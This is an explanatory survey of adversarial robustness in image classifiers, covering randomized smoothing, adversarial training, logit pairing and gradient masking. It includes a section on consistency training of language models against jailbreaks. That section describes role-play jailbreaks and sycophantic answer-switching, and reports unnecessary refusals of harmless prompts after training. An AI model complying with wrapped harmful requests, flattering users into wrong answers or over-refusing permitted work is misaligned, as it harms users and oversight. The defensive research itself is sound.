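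The same paper constructs an exception in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them. In many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a half-ball lies very close to its flat face, so a typical image is almost on the boundary. Random noise then changes its class with a probability that does not approach zero as the dimension grows. A classifier can withstand random noise but remain vulnerable to worst-case perturbations only when there is a gap between the images and the boundary. In the linear example, the gap of 0.5 is small compared with the total length of the noise but five times its typical size in any one direction.

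### Errors in noise as a measure of distance

The same geometry also supports a more hopeful argument. For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise fixes the distance to the nearest error exactly, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, the distance is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

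where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, although the noise itself is 5.5 long. Anyone who sees errors at a measurable rate in noise should therefore expect an adversarial perturbation close by. It also follows that a network can only push its errors farther away by making fewer of them in noise, and the other way round.

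The linear classifier from before looks perfect at σ = 0.1, so testing it requires more noise. At σ = 0.215, it misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, and a few thousand copies are enough to recover the distance of 0.5.

The link between random noise and worst-case perturbations is exact only if the noise is Gaussian, independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, the distance is the $L_2$ distance, and the noise doesn't change the right answer. Most importantly, the inputs that the network gets wrong must fill everything on the far side of a plane. Real networks meet this last condition only approximately, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from it.

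For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured the noise level at which a network's error rate reached 1% and the distance to the nearest error that an iterative gradient attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict, both in networks with ordinary training and in networks trained on noise. The largest departure from this prediction was in a network with adversarial training, which uses perturbations chosen to raise the loss most. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied.

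The formula can fit individual images less well. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula therefore puts the nearest image classified as a poodle at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network would have classified 38% of the noisy copies as indris. Either noise often caused this error, or the boundary there is far from flat.

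The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, gives a version of the link that assumes nothing about the shape of the network's decision boundary. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, in which the median distance equals this limit. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, the error rate must be no more than 3 in 10 million, as in the linear example.

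However, the theorem concerns the noisy copies, and an attacker usually starts from the clean image. A thin spike of errors could reach almost to the clean image but take up so little space that noise almost never lands in it. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but did no better in noise. They attributed this to a decision boundary that is not close to flat.

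The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Sutton and colleagues kept the noise to a fixed multiple of the attack's length, and at that strength the absence of errors means little. Ford and colleagues raised the noise until errors appeared, which gives a usable estimate of the distance to the decision boundary if the boundary is roughly flat. They also tested several published defences that had later turned out to hide the gradient without adding robustness, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise takes little compute and seems worthwhile as a first test of a defence, although a defence that passes may still fail against an attacker.

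### What training on noise buys

Training on noise most reliably improves accuracy on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.4. This raised its accuracy on noisy images, averaged over five strengths, from 40.3% to 67.5%. Across all the corruptions they tested, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under changed contrast.

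Even the gain in accuracy on noisy images can be brittle. At the strongest noise level, the network was 57% accurate on images with noise added in memory, but 10% accurate on noisy images saved as JPEG files. Errors on noisy images are also hard to eliminate. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

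Whether this training also helps against attackers is where the two groups disagree. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, smaller than the one from adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues found next to none. They added uniform noise to the training images for nine of their CIFAR-10 tasks, with these average results on test images:

| Largest noise per pixel value in training | Accuracy | Changed by the attack | Mean $L_2$ length of the attack |
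|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The loss of accuracy is clear, but the third column could miss a moderate gain in robustness. It counts an image if any step up to a length of 5 changes the answer, and 5 is very large for images of this size. The last column seems more informative and suggests that mild noise made the networks easier to attack, but its lengths also come from a single gradient direction, and noise training may only have turned the gradient to point more directly at the boundary. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain using a stronger attack with 100 steps and smaller budgets, so their result is more credible.

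### Randomized smoothing

Noise can yield a guarantee if one changes what the system outputs. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of the input, runs a network on each, and outputs the class that gets the most votes. If $f$ is the network and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of strength σ, the new classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move $x$ without changing the vote. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is more than one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

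$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. With $p$ = 0.9 it falls to 0.32, and at one half it reaches zero. (A sharper version of the formula uses the runner-up's share as well, which helps when the remaining votes are split among many classes.)

The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced the observed vote. Suppose the attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the winning class loses votes wherever the shifted cloud covers points that $f$ assigns to another class. Among all networks that give the winner a share $p$ around the original image, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics on the best way to tell two distributions apart. That boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$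 away from the image, and after the shift the winner's share is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. Since some network actually has this worst boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone. Earlier proofs had given smaller radii for the same vote.

The radius is exact for the linear classifier from the start of the section. With σ = 0.25, the boundary at 0.5 is two standard deviations away, so 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side and the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

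The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for networks of any size and design. But the guarantee covers only the vote, and $f$ may still make an error right next to the image. Such an error hardly affects $g$ if few noisy copies land on it. Smoothing therefore avoids the faulty inference that a network stable under noise is also stable under attack. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the prediction is correct, since a constant $f$ produces a unanimous vote on every image.

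### Sampling, and an objection to it

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for that class's share. The procedure abstains if this limit is not above one half. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 100 unanimous copies at the same σ, the radius would be 0.38.

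Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need exponentially many samples in high dimensions, because almost no random perturbation changes the class even when an adversarial one is very near. This is right for their own noise. If the noise is ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, a CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 standard deviations from the boundary, and certifying the full distance would take more than 400 million noisy copies, all classified the same way.

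However, the number of copies needed depends on the ratio between the boundary distance and σ, which the designer chooses. In the linear example with σ = 0.25, the noise vector has a length of about 14, or 28 times the distance to the boundary, yet 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.49 out of a possible 0.5. Copies that agree are as informative as errors, so smoothing does not depend on finding a rare error. It is limited by the network's ability to recognise images through very strong noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that large photographs stay recognisable at noise levels that obscure small ones, which partly makes up for the higher dimension of large images.

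### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee at least that large. Apart from the small sampling error, it is a lower limit on the robust accuracy of the vote, whatever the attacker knows or tries. Cohen and colleagues reported these results in 2019 for ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

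| σ | Accuracy on clean images | $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

At the time, no other method could certify robustness on full-size ImageNet photographs. Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls even without an attack.

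The radii are also small compared with the changes an attacker might make. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by one brightness step has an $L_2$ length of 1.5, which is beyond the first two rows of the table. The guarantee is more useful against changes concentrated in a few places, since a radius of 1.0 covers changing 100 values by 25 steps each. The certified region is an $L_2$ ball because the noise is equally strong in all directions. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later researchers used other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, and others proved negative results about smoothing.

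With 100,000 copies per image, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. A newer card is faster but must still run 100,000 passes through the network. Predicting without a certificate requires much less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and was correct 65% of the time, though it still needed a hundred times as much computation as a single pass.

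This quicker procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call. On ordinary photographs it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain much more often, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot change the winner but may bring the vote close to a tie. A system that uses smoothing therefore still needs a fallback for inputs on which the procedure abstains.

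### Training the network that votes

The radius depends on how consistently the network classifies noisy copies, and ordinary training doesn't include images with this much noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore augmented their training data with Gaussian noise of the same σ as in the vote. Training on noise helps far more here than as a defence on its own, because the vote turns any gain in consistency into a larger guarantee. At σ = 0.25, raising the winning class's share of the vote from 90% to 99% extends the radius from 0.32 to 0.58.

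Stability training is another way to get this consistency. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) uses the Rényi divergence to derive a certified radius for noisy classifiers, and adds stability training to improve accuracy under noise, which also improves the certified bound. Zheng and colleagues had wanted stable outputs for their own sake. Here, stability matters because the network then assigns more noisy copies to the class it would have chosen without noise. If that class is wrong, the same training increases the majority for a wrong answer, which may then be certified. Certified accuracy does not count such cases as correct, but a user who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the answer is right.

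Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a somewhat larger radius than the 2018 proof for the same vote. The formula holds however the network is trained, so it applies to a network with stability training without any change. The voting network can also be trained on adversarial examples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes a 2019 method that added adversarial training to Gaussian smoothing and achieved the largest certified $L_2$ radii of its time.

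## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training runs an attack on the network at every training step. Instead of adding random noise to an image, the training program looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues made this affordable in 2014 with their one-step attack. They gave the clean image and the attacked copy equal weight:

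$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The attacked copy keeps its correct label $y$, and the program recomputes the perturbation from the current weights each time an image is reused. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% at ε = 0.25. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of the same size added, and its error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 90%. The error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so robustness did not seem to reduce clean accuracy in this first experiment.

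### Why one step is not enough

The 17.9% figure is for the same attack that the network had trained on. This one-step attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, so for each image it tests one corner of the box of permitted perturbations, which has $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 image.

Training can lower a network's loss at the chosen corner in two ways. The network can become flatter throughout the box, as the designer intends, or its gradient at the clean image can change so that the attack picks a harmless corner while harmful perturbations remain elsewhere in the box. The second is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads an attacker to the network's remaining errors.

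*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a related failure called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation's pattern instead of recognising the object. At large budgets, the paper's networks with one-step training did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to an iterative attack. At small budgets, one-step training works reasonably well because the loss is often close to linear inside the box, so one long step ends near where many short steps would.

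Under gradient masking, knowing a network's weights no longer helps an attacker, and a tester can check for this. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), networks with one-step training resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks transferred from other networks.

One-step training is still appealing because it takes little computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds noise before the step, with training on a ten-step attack. On CIFAR-100, the one-step method's robust accuracy was within about one percentage point of the ten-step method's at the three smaller of four perturbation sizes. At the largest size, robust accuracy was 0.00% for the one-step method and 4.13% for the ten-step method, so neither produced a useful classifier.

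### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues treat the whole procedure as a single optimisation problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ with the highest loss within the budget. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights θ that keep even this highest loss low. For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and one round of training goes like this:

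1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift every pixel value by its own random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Update the weights as in ordinary training, using only the attacked images and their correct labels.

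This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Apart from its random start, it is the same as the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. Seven steps of 2 can move a value most of the way across the box, from −8 to +6. The attack needs seven gradient computations and the weight update needs another, so a round takes about eight times as long as a round of ordinary training.

The fifth step treats the attacked image as fixed, although different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

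They also checked how well PGD solves the inner problem. For several test images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points in the box. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any gradient-based attack. They also describe a low maximum loss as a guarantee that no permitted perturbation can fool the network. This holds only for the true maximum, whereas PGD finds a lower bound on it, and they concede that isolated worse points could exist.

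Network size mattered a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task from clean images. For CIFAR-10, they therefore used a network with layers ten times as wide.

This wide network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, its accuracy was 64.2%. Knowing the weights therefore helped the attacker, as expected when the gradients are informative.

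### TRADES

Stability training compares the network's output for a clean image with its output for a noisy copy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept this structure in a method called TRADES, but replaced the noisy copy with the worst copy that an attack can find. With the divergence as the distance $D$, the two losses are

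$$\text{Stability training:} \quad L_0(x, y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x + \eta)\big), \quad \eta \text{ random}$$

$$\text{TRADES:} \quad L_0(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x + \delta)\big)$$

The search for δ takes a few PGD steps, as in Mądry and colleagues' loop, but maximizes the divergence instead of the classification loss. It cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there.

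Only the first term contains the correct label. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the second term pulls the output for the attacked copy towards the same wrong answer, as stability training does, whereas Mądry and colleagues' loss pulls it towards the right one. However, because the second term needs no labels, it can also be applied to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes such an extension, in which the outputs of a separate, normally trained network replace the labels.

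Zhang and colleagues derive the two terms from a division of the robust error, which is the share of images that a permitted perturbation can get misclassified:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right when clean but wrong under some perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.7% and, against the 20-step attack, a boundary error of about 41.5%. A constant function has only natural error.

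The coefficient β determines how much natural error can be traded for a lower boundary error. Suppose the worst perturbation of the cat photograph (66% "cat", 24% "dog") swaps the two probabilities, so that the clean loss is 0.415 and the divergence 0.417. A second, less confident network gives "cat" 40% and "dog" less, and no perturbation changes its output, so its clean loss is 0.916 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.832 for the first network and 0.916 for the second, so training favours the first, even though an attacker can fool it. Above β = 1.2, the second network has the lower total loss.

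In this example the cautious network loses confidence but still classifies the clean photograph correctly. Clean accuracy falls when the network cannot be flat around every training image and still change its prediction between them. With a large β, it then misclassifies some of the harder images but stays stable on the rest. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and as β grows without limit the best solution approaches a constant function.

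TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a public contest between attacks and defences.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had proposed a similar penalty a year before TRADES. They argued that adversarial training gives the clean image and its attacked copy the same label, but no sign that the two are more alike than any other two pictures of a cat. So they added a penalty on the squared distance between the logits $z$ of the two versions:

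$$J(\text{clean and attacked images}) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

Kannan and colleagues aimed to defend ImageNet classifiers, which nobody had yet managed with PGD training. Training one network took about six days on 53 graphics cards. They tested their networks with targeted attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Earlier defences had classified at most 1.5% of the attacked images correctly. PGD training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images raised this to 3.9%, and logit pairing raised it to 27.9%.

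The paper's attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, which should have been a warning. A pixel needs eight steps of 2/255 to move from its original value to the edge of the budget, so an attack that went in the wrong direction for a while had almost no steps left to recover.

Kannan and colleagues also ran a control experiment, which they called clean logit pairing. They penalised differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, and trained on no attacked images. To their surprise, networks that classified handwritten digits and house numbers became highly resistant to PGD. They considered this a promising defence that needed much less computation. It is hard to see, though, why giving a 3 and an 8 similar logits would move the network's errors farther from either image.

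Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. When Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, accuracy fell considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, made the network output the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images, and the network classified 0.6% correctly. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. The perturbation budget was 16/255, as in the original claim.

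Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) adds that Engstrom and colleagues tested a network whose classification loss was computed only on clean images during training, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

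Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested many more combinations of attack settings, with larger steps, more of them, and up to 10,000 random starts per image. The table shows some of their results. Logit squeezing is a variant that penalises large logits. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Under the usual PGD attack | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
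| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | PGD training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD training, half the images attacked | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | The same with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD training, all images attacked | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
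| Tiny ImageNet | The same with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model appears to be the most robust of the five Tiny ImageNet networks under the usual attack, but it is the least robust under the strongest one. Pairing added about four points of accuracy under attack when half of the training images were attacked. When all of them were attacked, it added only 0.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, it added about three points when half of the training images were attacked. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether these small gains are real or whether a better attack would remove them.

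### How a pairing penalty hides errors

A penalty on logits can shrink without any gain in robustness. In the cat example, an attack that swaps the logits 4 and 3 gives a squared distance of 2, so with λ = 1 the clean loss and the penalty add up to 2.415. If the network divides all its logits by ten, the attack still changes the prediction from cat to dog, but the penalty drops to 0.02. The clean loss rises to 1.983 because the network is much less confident, but the total still falls to 2.003. Kannan and colleagues suspected that clean logit pairing worked by making the logits smaller, and tried logit squeezing for that reason.

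PGD failed because the loss around each image had changed shape. Smaller logits alone would not have stopped it, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found that it was sometimes bumpier than in an undefended network, with a dip close to the image. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima, so an attack that started in the wrong place got stuck at a low one. For some digits, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to a misclassification.

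Training can produce such a surface because the penalty applies only to the copy that the training attack finds. If the attack gets stuck near the clean image, the two sets of logits are similar and the penalty is low, even if the network makes errors elsewhere in the box. A more thorough attack finds those errors.

Engstrom and colleagues also blame the form of Kannan and colleagues' loss, which includes clean images where Mądry and colleagues' does not, and the use of targeted attacks in training, which push an image only towards one particular wrong class. The objection to targeted attacks is convincing, and Mosbach and colleagues confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training against untargeted attacks gives more robustness. The objection to clean images is less convincing, because TRADES also computes its classification loss on them. The two-term form does not prevent gradient masking, so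 a designer has to rely on a strong search for perturbations during training and an even stronger one in testing.

Attacks that don't use exact gradients can overestimate a network's robustness. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. Under this attack, the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing had 44.8% accuracy, but its true worst-case accuracy was at most 4.1%.

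### Robust accuracy since then

Tests are now more uniform. For adversarial attacks, the RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in its four main rankings with ordinary networks. The most robust network in each ranking was the following:

| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
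|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after adversarial training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks an entry by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That entry has the same architecture, so it may well be the network that MeanSparse modified. As of July 2026, Bunzel found no network in RobustBench newer than 2024.

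On CIFAR-10, the natural error has fallen from 12.7% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 6.4% for the best network, and the boundary error has fallen from about 41.5% to 18.3%. The newer boundary error was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the 20-step attack used on the earlier network. AutoAttack still fools the best network on almost one in five of the images the network classifies correctly when clean, and the real share may be higher.

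Bunzel does not report how much computation training takes, but the number of training images gives some idea. The two leading CIFAR-10 networks of 2023 each trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, according to a copy of an older RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. Training requires an attack on every image, and Kannan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training time grows in proportion to the number of attack steps.

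The measured loss of clean accuracy depends on which networks are compared. The leading ImageNet network is 12.2 points behind the best ordinarily trained one, but the two have different architectures. For the networks that Bunzel could compare with an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same architecture, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older networks, so they probably overstate the loss for the newest ones.

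Researchers disagree about whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel recounts that a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues found the trade-off inherent, while others have argued that a better definition of robustness or better training could reconcile robustness with accuracy. The gap has narrowed over the years, but none of the 186 networks matches the best ordinary network on clean images.

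### Outside the trained budget

These figures all apply to one norm and one budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply for perturbations slightly larger than that. The decline is more gradual for natural photographs, but still steep. In the 2025 comparison on CIFAR-100, ten-step training gave a robust accuracy of 23.78% at the smallest perturbation size and 4.13% at the largest.

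Under a different norm, even a small budget can let an attacker move far outside the box. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by 127 brightness levels, sixteen times the limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues report that their digit network also kept good accuracy under $L_2$ perturbations as large as 4.5, a size that can confuse a person. However, they measured this with PGD alone, and the case of logit pairing is a reason for caution about such results.

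Kannan and colleagues say that real attackers would probably use changes that no norm describes well, such as a printed sticker. They studied norm-bounded perturbations because these are easier to compare. An $L_\infty$ budget also excludes a slight rotation of the photograph, which can change many pixel values by far more than 8 levels but hardly changes what a person sees.

### Consistency training of language models

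Language models have a similar weakness. A model may refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions but comply when the user wraps the same request in a role-play, which is one kind of jailbreak. It may also answer a factual question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user says they prefer it, which is called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to prompts with these additions as they would to the plain versions.

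They compared two versions of this. One is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, which works on the output. The model answers the plain prompt, then trains for one pass through the data to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. This is stability training with the clean output held fixed.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state instead. If $h$ stands for the activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$, it minimises the average of

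$$\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped prompt}) - h^{\text{initial}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2$$

where "initial" refers to the model before this training. Irpan and colleagues first tried this at all token positions, but training became unstable, so they restricted it to the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The jailbreak experiments used only cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied when it was wrapped in a jailbreak, between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The tests covered jailbreaks, including unfamiliar ones, and harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. The table shows two of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

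| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
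| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training on outputs stopped far more jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from almost none. Some other training settings had both effects to a lesser degree. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless prompts with proper answers would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this. The two sets of harmless prompts have only 86 and 105 prompts, so the differences on XSTest are within the margin of error.

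The two versions did about equally well against sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion in 67.8% of cases before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its accuracy on unaltered questions rose slightly. Gemini started at 86.0% and gained much less, reaching 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT.

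Gemma 3 4B could behave similarly on two prompts without having similar internal states. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on outputs in the sycophancy experiments, its activations for the plain and wrapped prompts moved farther apart. Training it on activations hardly reduced the loss on outputs.

If a model complies with a dangerous request in plain form, training would teach it to comply when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from the training data. Their method is closer to stability training than to TRADES, because the wrapped prompts come from a prepared collection rather than from a search for the worst one during training. The low attack success rates therefore apply to attackers who use roughly the same kinds of jailbreaks, and an attacker who optimises a prompt against the trained model may do considerably better.

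## Detector subnetworks

Stability training and adversarial training both alter the classifier, whereas a detector subnetwork leaves it unchanged. Metzen and colleagues build theirs in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. Run one attack on the classifier to make an adversarial copy of every training image. The originals get the label 0 and the copies the label 1, which gives a balanced training set of twice the original size.
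3. Freeze the classifier's weights.
4. Attach a branch to one of the classifier's layers and train it to predict the label, using the cross-entropy as the loss.

The branch outputs a number $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ between 0 and 1, which Metzen and colleagues interpret as the probability that the image is adversarial. Because the classifier's weights are frozen, its predictions stay the same. Accuracy on clean images drops only when the detector flags some of them by mistake.

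The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet, a convolutional network made of blocks that each add a correction to their own input. It classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector branch at five points in the network.

| Attachment point | Position in the classifier | Feature maps | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD(0) | The input image | 3 | 32 × 32 |
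| AD(1) | After the first convolutional layer | 16 | 32 × 32 |
| AD(2) | After the first five blocks | 16 | 32 × 32 |
| AD(3) | After the next five blocks | 32 | 16 × 16 |
| AD(4) | After the last five blocks | 64 | 8 × 8 |

The branch has four convolutional layers, with 96, 192, 192 and 2 feature maps, and up to two pooling steps that reduce the resolution. It then averages each of the two final maps over all positions, so faint evidence from across the image can add up. Metzen and colleagues call the branch relatively small. It is shallow, but judging by the layer sizes, it has about half a million weights, slightly more than the classifier.

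### Detectability

Metzen and colleagues measure success by detectability, the detector's accuracy on a test set in which every clean image appears once as it is and once in an attacked version. The detector processes the two separately and never gets to compare them. With equal numbers of both, detectability is an average of two rates:

$$\text{detectability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{true positive rate} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}\right)$$

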